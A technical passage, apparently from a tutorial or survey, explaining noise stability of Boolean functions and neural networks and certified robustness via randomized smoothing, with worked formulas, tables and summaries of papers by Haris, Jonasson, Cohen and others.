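p = (1 − Stab_ρ(f)) / 2.

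This probability is the noise sensitivity of f at δ. In the voting example, it is the chance that the wrong candidate wins when each ballot has probability δ of being misread.

### The Fourier formula

Every function of bits is a sum of products of bits, each with its own coefficient. The majority of three bits, for instance, is

maj(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

With votes of 1, 1 and −1, the first three terms add up to ½ and the last contributes another ½, so the output is 1.

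There is a general recipe for finding the coefficients. For any string a, multiply together the factors (1 + a_i·x_i)/2 for all n bits. The result is 1 when x = a and 0 for every other string, because a single mismatched bit makes its factor zero. Multiplying this by f(a) and adding over all strings a gives back f, and expanding the brackets leaves a sum of products of bits:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x), summed over all sets S of bit positions.

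This is the Fourier expansion of f, where χ_S(x) is the product of the bits in S and f̂(S) is the coefficient of that product. For the empty set, the product is the constant 1 and the coefficient is the mean of f. The degree of a term is |S|, the number of bits in S.

Two different products are uncorrelated because at least one bit appears in only one of them. That bit is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the two products multiplied together average to zero. The cross terms therefore vanish when we average f², leaving E[f²] = Σ f̂(S)². The squared coefficient of a term is its weight. If f returns only 1 and −1, the weights add up to 1, as the four weights of ¼ do for the majority of three bits.

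The cross terms vanish from E[f(x)f(y)] for the same reason. For a single set S, the product χ_S(x)·χ_S(y) consists of |S| independent pairs x_i·y_i, each with average ρ, so its average is ρ^|S|. This gives

Stab_ρ(f) = Σ ρ^|S| f̂(S)².

Noise therefore multiplies a term's contribution by ρ for each bit the term contains. For the majority of three bits, the stability is ¾ρ + ¼ρ³. At δ = 0.1, ρ is 0.8 and the stability is 0.728, so the outputs disagree 13.6% of the time.

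### One bit, majority and parity

A function that copies one bit has a single term of degree 1, so its stability is ρ. At δ = 0.1, noise flips that bit 10% of the time, so its outputs also disagree 10% of the time.

The parity of 15 bits, written with values of 1 and −1, is the product of all 15. Its stability is 0.8¹⁵, or about 0.035, so its outputs disagree 48.2% of the time, close to the 50% expected from two independent coin tosses.

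For the majority of many bits, there is a geometric argument. The vote totals of x and y, divided by √n, behave approximately like two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ. Two such variables are the coordinates of one random point in the plane, measured along two directions at an angle of arccos ρ to each other. Their signs differ when the point falls in one of two opposite wedges, each of angle arccos ρ, and every angle is equally likely. As n grows, the disagreement probability therefore approaches

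p = arccos(ρ) / π,

which is about 20.5% at ρ = 0.8. Adding more voters barely changes this figure once there are many of them, since the winning margin grows at the same rate as the number of net changes from misread ballots.

### Average sensitivity is the slope at zero noise

The average sensitivity I(f), the expected number of single-bit changes that alter the output, also has a Fourier formula. Flipping bit i reverses the sign of every product that contains it and leaves the others alone. The probability that the flip changes the output, which is called the influence of bit i, equals the total weight of the terms containing i. Adding up the influences counts each term once for every bit in it, so

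I(f) = Σ |S| f̂(S)².

The derivative of ρ^|S| at ρ = 1 is |S|, so average sensitivity is the slope of the noise stability at ρ = 1. The disagreement probability is at most δ·I(f). For very small δ it is approximately δ·I(f), because two flips at once are rare.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Disagreement at δ = 0.01 | Disagreement at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1 | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| Majority of n bits, n large | about 0.80√n | 6.4% | 20.5% |
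| Parity of 15 bits | 15 | 13.1% | 48.2% |

One vote changes the majority only when the other n − 1 votes are tied, so the majority entry for average sensitivity comes from the chance of a tie. O'Donnell gives this chance as about √(2/π)/√n for each bit. Summed over 15 bits, this gives an average sensitivity of about 3.1.

Functions with equal average sensitivity can have very different noise stabilities. The majority of 625 bits and the parity of 20 of those bits both have an average sensitivity of about 20. At δ = 0.1, the majority's outputs disagree about 20% of the time and the parity's about 49%. Majority's stability curve is steep at ρ = 1 because many inputs are nearly tied, but it soon flattens because most are not.

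The two measures agree much better when noise flips one bit on average (δ = 1/n). The disagreement probability then lies between 0.43·I(f)/n and I(f)/n (O'Donnell sets the proof as an exercise), so a tester can use noise at this level to estimate average sensitivity to within a factor of about 2.3.

### What high stability implies

A balanced function, meaning one that returns 1 and −1 equally often, has stability of at most ρ, because its constant term is zero and noise multiplies every other term by ρ or less. At δ = 0.1, its outputs therefore disagree at least 10% of the time. Its stability equals ρ only if all its weight is on terms of degree 1, and the only such functions with outputs of ±1 copy one bit or reverse it.

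The limit is lower for functions in which no single bit matters much. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2010) proved in *Noise stability of functions with low influences* that a balanced function whose influences are all small cannot be much more stable than majority. If the outputs of a balanced function of many bits disagree only 14% of the time at δ = 0.1, well below the 20.5% for majority, then at least one bit must have a substantial influence. The majority of three bits disagrees at close to this 14% rate, and each of its bits has influence ½.

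An unbalanced function can be highly stable just because it returns the same value on most inputs. A constant function, for example, is perfectly stable. If f returns −1 on only 1% of inputs, its outputs can disagree only when x or y is one of those inputs, which happens at most 2% of the time however strong the noise. Two unrelated inputs would give different outputs 1.98% of the time, so a disagreement rate of 1.9%, though low, would mean that noise had destroyed nearly all the correlation between the outputs. Testers therefore need to report how often the classifier returns each label along with its noise stability.

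### Real-valued inputs

For real-valued inputs, noise stability compares a Gaussian vector X with Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)Z, where Z is independent noise. At ρ = 0.8, Y = 0.8X + 0.6Z, which is a large perturbation of X.

Hermite polynomials replace the products of bits. In one variable, the first three are 1, x and (x² − 1)/√2. They are uncorrelated under the Gaussian distribution, and each has an average square of 1. With several variables, each term is a product of these polynomials, one for each coordinate, and its degree is the sum of their degrees. Noise again multiplies the contribution of a term of degree k by ρᵏ, so the stability is still the sum over all terms of ρᵏ times the squared coefficient.

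For the linear classifier with w = (2.4, 3.2) and b = −0.8, the boundary lies 0.2 from the origin. At ρ = 0.8, the classifier's labels disagree 20.1% of the time. If the boundary went through the origin, they would disagree 20.5% of the time, the same as for a large majority vote. Moving the boundary to a distance of 3 would reduce disagreement to below 0.3%, because only about 0.13% of Gaussian inputs would lie beyond it.

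Borell proved that regions with a flat boundary are the most stable under noise among all regions with the same Gaussian probability. *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* refines this theorem. A two-class classifier that divides Gaussian inputs equally therefore has at least 20.5% disagreement at ρ = 0.8. The minimum for bits was 10% because a bit is never close to zero, whereas a Gaussian coordinate often is.

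### Real-valued scores

Many classifiers return scores, and multiplying a score by 10 multiplies E[f(X)f(Y)] by 100. To remove the scale, one divides the stability by E[f²], the value it would have without noise. The result still depends on any constant that the model adds to its score. Take the score 10 + parity(x) for 15 bits at δ = 0.1. Its stability is 100.035 and its average square is 101, so the ratio is 0.99, although noise almost completely scrambles the part that varies. Subtracting the mean first gives the correlation between the two scores,

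( E[f(X)f(Y)] − E[f]² ) / ( E[f²] − E[f]² ),

which is 0.035. For a constant score, this fraction is 0/0 and has no value.

### Estimating it from outputs

A tester can estimate the noise stability of a classifier's labels as follows:

1. Draw N independent inputs and a noisy copy of each.
2. Query the classifier on all 2N strings or vectors.
3. Count the pairs with different labels, and divide by N to get the estimate p̂.
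4. For outputs of ±1, report 1 − 2p̂ as the stability.

An approximate 95% confidence interval for the disagreement probability is p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N). If 2,050 of 10,000 pairs disagree, the interval is 20.5% ± 0.8 percentage points, and the stability is 0.59 ± 0.016. If none of the pairs disagree, the formula wrongly gives an interval of width zero, while the exact 95% upper limit is about 0.03%.

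With more than two classes, each class k has a yes-or-no function, "the label is k", and the share of pairs that agree is the sum of these functions' noise stabilities. The Fourier formula applies to each function separately.

The formulas assume that the inputs are uniformly random bits or Gaussian vectors. A tester can still measure the average flip rate on photographs by comparing the classifier's outputs on them and on noisy copies. But the terms of the expansion are generally correlated on photographs, so the tester can't use the formulas to calculate the weights from that rate.

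### From stability to degree

The degree of a function is the largest degree of any term in its expansion, and is one measure of its complexity. Bun (2022) explains in *Spectral Concentration and Learning* that constants have degree 0, a function that copies one bit has degree 1, and a function that depends on k bits has degree at most k. A function's observed noise stability limits how much weight it can have at high degrees.

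Write ‖f‖² for E[f²], the total weight, and H for the weight at degree T or above. In the stability formula, the terms below degree T contribute at most their full weight, ‖f‖² − H. The others contribute at most ρᵀ·H. Therefore

Stab_ρ(f) ≤ ‖f‖² − H + ρᵀH = ‖f‖² − (1 − ρᵀ)H.

If the stability is at least (1 − η)‖f‖², then rearranging gives

H ≤ η‖f‖² / (1 − ρᵀ).

Suppose the normalized stability is 0.95 at ρ = 0.8, so η = 0.05. For T = 4, 1 − ρᵀ is about 0.59, so at most 8.5% of the weight can have degree 4 or above.

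To bring the limit below a chosen share ε of the total weight, we need ρᵀ ≤ 1 − η/ε, which means

T ≥ log(1 − η/ε) / log ρ.

Both logarithms are negative, so the ratio is positive. With η = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, it is about 3.1, so T = 4 suffices. The main text of *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* states this result with a logarithm to base 1/ρ but omits a minus sign, which would make the condition T ≥ −3.1 for these values. T = 0 would satisfy that condition, but H is then the entire weight, so it can't be below 10% of the total. The proof in the appendix has the correct sign.

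Average sensitivity gives a simpler bound on the same weight. Every unit of weight at degree T or above adds at least T to the average sensitivity, so H ≤ I(f)/T for outputs of ±1. The stability bound approaches this one as ρ tends to 1, because its numerator then shrinks like (1 − ρ)·I(f) and its denominator like (1 − ρ)·T. A tester who is free to choose ρ can therefore get a bound from stability at least as tight as the one from average sensitivity, apart from sampling error.

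Stability sometimes gives a much better bound than average sensitivity. For the majority of 625 bits and T = 15, average sensitivity gives a limit of 20/15, which is useless because the weight can't exceed 1. Stability at ρ = 0.9 limits the weight to about 36%, still well above the true figure of about 14%.

### Noise stability in transformers

Haris and colleagues propose noise stability as a measure of how simple a transformer's function is. Besides the difficulty with real-valued inputs, they object that average sensitivity fails to explain how strongly language models depend on a few tokens (words or pieces of words) in their input. Friedgut's theorem states that a function with average sensitivity I agrees, on all but at most a fraction ε of inputs, with some function that depends on at most 2^(c·I/ε) bits, where c is a constant. This bound grows exponentially with I.

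They measured the geometric influence of each token on the outputs of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, using texts of 256 tokens. They found 5 to 10 tokens that each held at least a tenth of the total influence. By their calculation, Friedgut's theorem allows up to 1,024 such tokens, but that limit doesn't restrict a text of 256 tokens, and no function can have more than 10 because the shares add up to 1. The count still shows that the influence is concentrated, since five such tokens hold at least half the total, whereas an equal division would give each token 0.4%. The first and last tokens had the most influence, and no token had zero influence.

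These measurements give a reason not to use Friedgut's theorem to count important tokens in a language model. They give little reason to reject sensitivity itself, because Haris and colleagues detected the concentration with geometric influence, a form of sensitivity for smooth functions.

They also compared the two upper limits on the weight at high degree, with T = 15 and 256 tokens. The table gives these limits, which they describe as percentages.

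| Model | Limit from noise stability | Limit from average sensitivity | Second limit divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 | 9.5 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 6 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 | 2.7 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2 |

The limit from noise stability is lower than the limit from average sensitivity for all four models. We would expect this from the algebra if ρ is well chosen, but the comparison does not include the value of ρ. Because the true weights are unknown, the table shows which limit is tighter but not how close either is to the true weights. The ranking of the models also depends on which limit is used. RoBERTa is far worse than BERT by average sensitivity but equal to it by noise stability.

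Haris and colleagues also derive how stability changes from layer to layer. For one ReLU unit with a standard Gaussian input,

E[ReLU(X)ReLU(Y)] = ( √(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ) ) / 2π.

At ρ = 0.8 this is about 0.41. They model a deep network by using this value as the correlation for the next layer, and after several layers it settles near 0.2. But 0.41 is not a correlation, because the average square of a ReLU output is ½, not 1. If every layer rescales its output to keep the average square at 1, the formula's value doubles. A correlation of 0.8 then becomes 0.83 after one layer and approaches 1 with more layers. The predicted loss of stability therefore comes from the outputs shrinking. Similarly, in their simulations of deep transformers, stability fell to zero when the weights made each layer's output smaller, and they attribute the fall partly to this shrinkage.

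### Training for stability

The same paper adds a reward for stability to the training loss. For each training text, the procedure replaces some tokens at random, runs the model on the original and the altered text, multiplies the two probabilities of each class and adds up the products. The sum is largest when the model puts all its probability on the same class both times, so the reward favours confidence as well as agreement. A model that always returned equal probabilities for 113 classes would be perfectly stable but would get a reward of 1/113.

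Small transformers learned faster with this reward. On addition modulo 113, the model suddenly started to do well on new examples after about 3,300 training iterations, down from 4,500. That is 27% fewer iterations, which Haris and colleagues call a 36% acceleration because 4,500/3,300 is about 1.36. On a parity task with some wrong training labels, they report a speed-up of about 35%.

The largest gain was in predicting the next token in Wikipedia text, where the model needed about 1,000 iterations instead of 4,000 to reach 70% accuracy. That model had four layers, a vocabulary of 500 tokens and 1,000 training examples. The gain varied across the many settings of ρ and reward strength that Haris and colleagues tried. They did not attack the trained models or measure how far an input had to move before its label changed, and faster training is not evidence of resistance to attack.

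The parity experiments without the reward show another limit. An untrained transformer had high noise stability, and it had to become less stable to learn the parity function accurately. During training, its stability fell toward that of the parity function, and this fall began well before the error on new examples dropped.

Suppose a classifier gives the wrong answer on 5% of uniformly random inputs. Its answers on x and y are both correct at least 90% of the time, so its disagreement rate can be at most 10 percentage points below that of the correct function. The parity of three bits has a disagreement rate of 43.75% at ρ = ½. Any classifier that computes it with 95% accuracy must therefore have a disagreement rate of at least 33.75%, so a very stable classifier would be inaccurate on this task.

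### Networks with random weights

In *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023) determine whether depth alone can make a neural network classifier unstable when its weights are random, as they are at the start of training. The inputs are bits, and every unit returns the sign of a weighted sum with no added constant.

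Their definitions describe what happens as the number of bits n grows. A sequence of functions is noise sensitive if, at every fixed δ > 0, the covariance between f(x) and f(y) tends to zero. It is noise stable if a small enough δ brings the disagreement probability below any chosen level for all n at once. Parity is noise sensitive, while majority and all weighted majorities are noise stable.

In the first model, each layer has n units and all weights are independent standard Gaussian variables. The network is noise stable if the number of layers stays bounded as n grows, but noise sensitive with high probability if the number of layers tends to infinity, even slowly.

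The formula for majority explains the difference. If x and y differ in a share p of their bits, the two weighted sums at a unit in the next layer are Gaussian with correlation 1 − 2p, so their signs differ with probability arccos(1 − 2p)/π. If 1% of the bits differ initially, the expected share is about 6.4% after one layer. Applying the formula repeatedly gives roughly 16%, 26%, 34%, 40% and 44% after the next five layers, approaching 50%. A small enough initial difference therefore stays small through a fixed number of layers, but no fixed share of flipped bits is small enough to stay small as the number of layers keeps growing.

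For these fully connected networks, the result about growing depth holds for any distribution of inputs and any noise that, with high probability, changes at least one bit. Flipping one bit out of 1,000 changes about 20 units in the first layer on average.

Jonasson and colleagues also consider a model in which the weights that different units in a layer give to the same input have a common correlation, which tends to 1 as n grows. If the correlation approaches 1 fast enough, the units become so similar that the network is noise stable with high probability, but if it approaches 1 slowly enough, the network is still strongly noise sensitive.

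Their third model resembles a convolutional network. Each unit takes the majority of a window of 2k + 1 neighbouring units in the layer below, and the stride is the number of positions between the start of one window and the next. The resulting function is noise stable with a stride of 1 and noise sensitive with a stride of 2 or more. In the extreme case, the windows don't overlap. With windows of three bits, the formula for the majority of three shows that a difference of 10% grows to 13.6% after one layer, 17.9% after two and 22.6% after three.

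These networks are all untrained, and practical networks rarely use sign units or bits drawn at random. Jonasson and colleagues regard the work mainly as a contribution to the theory of Boolean functions. The results prove that depth can amplify tiny changes before training, but training may strengthen or weaken the effect.

The high stability that Haris and colleagues observed in untrained transformers doesn't contradict these theorems. Their transformers return probabilities, and because the weights start small, these probabilities are probably almost the same for every input before training. A sign unit returns 1 or −1 however small its weights are, so small weights alone can't make its output nearly constant.

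## Certified radii from votes under noise

Randomized smoothing, unlike noise stability, compares a base classifier's outputs under noise around a single input and converts the result into a distance. This distance applies to the smoothed classifier, which assigns each input the label that the base classifier outputs most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to that input.

### From privacy to robustness

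The first certificates of this kind came from differential privacy. A randomized computation on a database is differentially private if changing one record barely alters the probability of any result. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their network adds enough noise, either to the image or after one of its layers, that a small change to the pixels can alter the network's average output only slightly.

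In symbols, a randomized function A is differentially private if, for any two inputs x and x′ within a chosen distance of each other and any set S of results,

P[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[A(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

In this definition ε and δ are numbers that set the strength of the guarantee. If A returns a score between 0 and 1 for each class, the expected scores obey the same inequality. An attacker would want to lower the top class's expected score and raise a rival's. Applying the inequality once to each class shows that the label can't change if

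E[top score] > e^{2ε} E[rival score] + (1 + e^ε) δ.

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, expected scores of 0.8 and 0.2 pass the test because the right-hand side is about 0.57. Scores of 0.7 and 0.3 fail because the right-hand side is then about 0.84.

This was the first certified defence to work at the scale of Google's Inception network on ImageNet, and versions of it cover changes to a few pixels as well as small changes to all of them. Its guarantee always understates how robust the smoothed classifier is. Cohen and colleagues replaced that guarantee with the largest radius that can be proved from the vote probabilities alone.

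### The theorem

Suppose that under the noise the base classifier returns A with probability p_A and its next most frequent label with probability p_B. The smoothed classifier then returns A at every input within an l2 distance of

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Often only p_A is available. The runner-up can have at most the remaining probability, 1 − p_A, and Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) equals −Φ⁻¹(p_A), so the formula becomes

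R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A),

which is positive when p_A is above 1/2.

Knowing p_B can make the certified radius much larger. At σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.6, the short formula gives a radius of 0.13. If the other votes are spread over many labels and the runner-up gets only 10%, the full formula gives 0.38. The full formula can also certify a label without a majority. At the same σ, p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.2 give a radius of 0.15.

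### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

Suppose an attacker shifts the input from x to x + δ. The noisy copies now scatter around x + δ, so the share of votes for A changes. To prove the theorem, we need to find how low that share could fall.

We know only the probability, p_A, that noise centred on x lands in the region the base classifier labels A. The worst region consistent with this is the one with the smallest probability under the shifted noise. We can build it from small pieces, starting with those that have the lowest ratio of shifted to original probability and adding more until their total probability under the original noise is p_A.

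For Gaussian noise, the ratio at a point z is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

It depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of the shift δ, and increases with that distance. The worst region is therefore a half-space, which is everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

Any other region with probability p_A leaves out part of this half-space and includes an equally probable part outside it. Every point outside the half-space has a higher ratio than every point inside, so the exchange increases the probability under the shifted noise. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing.

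The rest is arithmetic. Along the direction of the shift, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. For the half-space to have probability p_A, its boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x. It then lies only σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖ ahead of the shifted input, so the share of votes for A is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This is above 1/2 whenever ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which proves the short formula. For example, at σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.977, a shift of 0.25 leaves A with at least 84% of the votes, and a shift of 0.5 could reduce A's share to 50%.

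The proof of the full formula adds a half-space for the runner-up at the far end. The runner-up's share of the votes rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), and the radius R is the shift at which this upper limit meets the lower limit on the top class's share. Since the base classifier could have these flat boundaries, nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

Cohen and colleagues mention a later proof by other researchers that connects the theorem to the margin bounds. For each class, Φ⁻¹ of its vote probability is a function of the input with Lipschitz constant 1/σ, whatever the base classifier, so the noise provides the limit on slopes that ordinary networks lack. If we treat these functions as scores, the margin is Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), and the difference between two classes' scores has Lipschitz constant 2/σ. Dividing the margin by this constant gives R.

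### Certifying with a finite number of votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and choose the most frequent label.
2. Run it on a large number n of fresh noisy copies, such as 100,000, and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A that fails with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
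4. If the bound is above 1/2, put it into the short formula and return the label with its radius. Otherwise abstain.

The fresh copies are necessary because the confidence bound is valid only for a label chosen before the count. A label chosen after the count would tend to be one that, by chance, got more than its true share of the votes in that sample. If the small sample picks the wrong label, that label usually gets less than half the votes in the second count, and the procedure abstains.

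Suppose the label gets 99,000 of 100,000 votes at σ = 0.5. The observed share is 0.99, and the exact binomial lower bound at α = 0.001 is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, the certified radius is about 1.15. Using the observed share itself would give 1.16, but with no stated confidence level.

The α of 0.1% is the chance, for each input separately, that the random noise produces a false certificate. Up to ten certificates could therefore be expected to fail among 10,000 test images. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for the certified accuracy of a whole test set. With 500 images and an observed certified accuracy of 49%, their formula gives a true certified accuracy of at least 48.0% with 99.9% confidence.

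The number of votes also limits the radius. Even if all n votes agree, p_A could be slightly below 1. A label with probability p wins n votes in a row with probability pⁿ, so the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), the value of p at which pⁿ = α. For 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, this bound is about 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ. Even a classifier that gives every input the same label, and so has an infinite robustness radius, can't be certified for a larger radius with that many votes.

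| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p_A | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

By this formula, certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and certifying 5σ takes about 24 million. Cohen and colleagues put the number for 4σ at roughly 100,000. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) criticize that metric partly because it depends on the number of votes.

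### The radius belongs to the smoothed classifier

In the example with 99,000 votes, the base classifier gave a different label to 1,000 noisy copies, and it could also give a different label to x itself. To benefit from the radius of 1.15, a user therefore has to take the label from the vote every time.

Predicting a label takes far fewer votes than certifying a radius. Cohen and colleagues return the leading label if its lead over the runner-up is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and abstain otherwise. With 100 votes split between two labels and α = 0.001, a result of 67 to 33 is enough, but 66 to 34 is not. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, prediction with 100 votes took 0.15 seconds per image, whereas certification took 110 seconds. The procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes and on 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions with 100 votes were on images that the smoothed classifier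 got wrong, so accuracy was only slightly lower with 100 votes (65%) than with 10,000 (69%).

An attacker could exploit this. Inside the certified radius, a perturbation can't change the smoothed classifier's label, but it can bring the vote close to a tie, and the user would then get an abstention instead of a label. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A keeps a clear lead.

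### Choosing the noise level

A larger σ increases the radius for a given p_A, but it also makes the images harder to recognize, which lowers p_A. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent. The column for radius 0 gives the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unchanged images.

| σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
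| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

No row is best at every radius. The zeros come from the sampling limit, which is 0.46 at σ = 0.12 and 0.95 at σ = 0.25, so they don't mean that attacks at those radii succeed.

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.25, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical l2 length of about 14, while the largest certified radius is below 1. A network trained only on clean images may label these noisy copies poorly, so Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on noisy images. Other researchers put a denoiser, often a diffusion model, in front of an existing classifier and use the two together as the base classifier.

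Smoothing made certification feasible on ImageNet years before networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant did well there. At radius 1, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of 500 sampled images, with 57% accuracy on unchanged images. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt model trained for that radius scores well below both figures, but it certifies its own label with a single query and no chance of sampling error.

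### Limits for l-infinity distance

Changing each of d coordinates by t moves the input a distance of t√d in l2. An l2 radius therefore guarantees an l-infinity radius √d times smaller. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so a radius of 1.15 in l2 becomes 0.021 in l-infinity, or about 5 brightness steps out of 255. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so the same l2 radius guarantees an l-infinity radius of less than one brightness step.

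The usual l-infinity limit of 8/255 corresponds to an l2 distance of about 12.2 for such an image. Certifying that distance with 100,000 votes would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that switching to another kind of noise can't help much if the noise is independent and identically distributed across coordinates. They consider a base classifier that uses only the sum of all the coordinates, which for an image is its total brightness. The noise in this sum has standard deviation σ√d, while raising every coordinate by t raises the sum by td. Raising every coordinate by an amount of the order of σ/√d is therefore enough to flip the vote. This holds for any such noise because a sum of many independent terms is approximately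 Gaussian.

At p_A = 0.99 with two classes, their bound allows at most about three times the l-infinity radius that Gaussian noise of the same σ certifies. Uniform noise is worse, because if each coordinate's noise lies between −b and b, the certified l-infinity radius is below 2b/d, so it shrinks at least as fast as 1/d rather than 1/√d.

The problem remains even if the noise in different pixels is dependent. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, showed that any noise certifying a fixed l-infinity radius for all base classifiers must have variance that grows in proportion to d in 99% of the pixels. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) finds a similar limit for every method that uses only the probability of the winning label, and suggests collecting more information about the base classifier.

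These limits are less severe when d grows only because the same scene is shown at a higher resolution. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224-by-224 image into a 56-by-56 one and divides the standard deviation of the noise by 4. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a classifier can therefore tolerate a σ four times as large on the larger image. This offsets the increase in √d, so the l-infinity radius stays about the same.

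### Text and other discrete inputs

Gaussian noise makes no sense for a list of words or bits, but the proof works for other kinds of noise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes the general form, in which a certificate needs a distribution of noisy copies around each input and a limit on how much the probability of any set of copies can change when the input changes.

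Suppose the noise flips each bit of the input with probability 0.2, and an attacker changes one bit. Noisy copies that show the original value of that bit have total probability 0.8 before the attack and 0.2 after it, while the other copies go from 0.2 to 0.8. In the worst case, all the copies that become rarer vote for A, and the other copies supply only the rest of A's share. If p_A = 0.95, the first group contributes 0.8, which shrinks to 0.2, and the second contributes 0.15, which grows fourfold to 0.6. A's new share is therefore at least 0.8, which is above one half, so the label cannot change. If p_A = 0.85, the worst-case share is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and there is no certificate, because a certificate requires p_A to be above 0.875.

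For text, the noise can hide words. If it hides each word independently with probability 0.9, a changed word is visible in 10% of the copies, so the share of votes for A can fall by at most 10 percentage points. Any p_A above 60% then certifies the label against replacing any one word. With three replaced words, at least one is visible in 27% of the copies, so p_A must exceed 77%. The base classifier has the difficult task of recognizing the text from about a tenth of its words.

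When words can be added or removed, the direction of the change matters, whereas for l2 distance the two directions are the same. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explain in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that if an attacker can insert words, the user receives the longer text and has to certify that deleting words wouldn't change its label.

### Predicting the radius with a second network

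At 110 seconds per image, certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, replace the votes with a second network, the surrogate. It starts as a copy of the base classifier and learns to predict each label's share of the votes from a single pass over the clean image.

The surrogate's predicted share can be too high, so they subtract a safety allowance. For each calibration image, they draw noisy votes to get a lower confidence bound on the true share of the surrogate's chosen label. The surrogate's error on that image is its predicted share minus this bound. With 999 calibration images and an error allowance of 5%, the safety allowance is the 950th smallest error. If the surrogate predicts 0.99 for a new image and the safety allowance is 0.03, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.5 ×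 Φ⁻¹(0.96), or about 0.88.

In tests on image benchmarks, certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of that from ordinary sampling, and a single pass replaced up to 10,000 passes on noisy inputs. Building the surrogate took about as much computation as it saved over 100,000 queries.

But RRISE's guarantee is weaker than that of ordinary smoothing, where the failure probability of 0.1% holds for every input, including one chosen by an attacker who can't predict the noise. In RRISE the failure probability is an average over new images drawn from the same source as the calibration images. If the surrogate overestimates the share for an image, that image will get the same wrong radius every time, and an attacker can look for such images.

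The average also includes images that aren't certified. If the total failure rate is 5% and only half the images get a positive radius, up to 10% of the certificates could be wrong.

### Cheap approvals with an average guarantee

Zargarbashi and colleagues also replace the individual guarantee with an average one, but theirs covers attacked inputs. Their method, ProxC, runs a quick test on each input, such as checking whether the top score exceeds a threshold. A false approval occurs when an input passes the test even though an attack has changed its label. They set the threshold so that false approvals occur at most a chosen share of the time, such as 5%, on average over clean inputs and for any attack up to a chosen radius r.

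The calibration uses only clean, unlabelled inputs. One version adds noise to them and measures the false approval rate, which has the same bound as a vote share. If an attack shifts an input by r, a rate of p can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). To guarantee a rate of at most 5% under attack with r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the threshold must keep the rate on unattacked inputs at or below 2.7%.

With these settings on ImageNet, smoothing with 2,000 passes per image certified 70.1% of images. The faster test used one pass, plus 50 to choose the label by vote, and approved 56.1% with a measured error of 2.3%. Using the full vote only on images the faster test did not approve raised the share to 72.4%, at an average of 829 passes. The combined share can exceed smoothing's because the faster test approves some images that smoothing would reject.

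The remaining guarantee limits only the long-run rate of false approvals. It doesn't hold for each image or class separately, and the rate can exceed 5% if the calibration set happens to be unrepresentative.

### Noise levels that depend on the input

The best σ varies from image to image, but choosing it separately for each image without safeguards invalidates the certificate. The theorem compares votes at x and x + δ under the same σ, and a rule that gives σ = 0.5 at x might give σ = 0.25 at x + δ.

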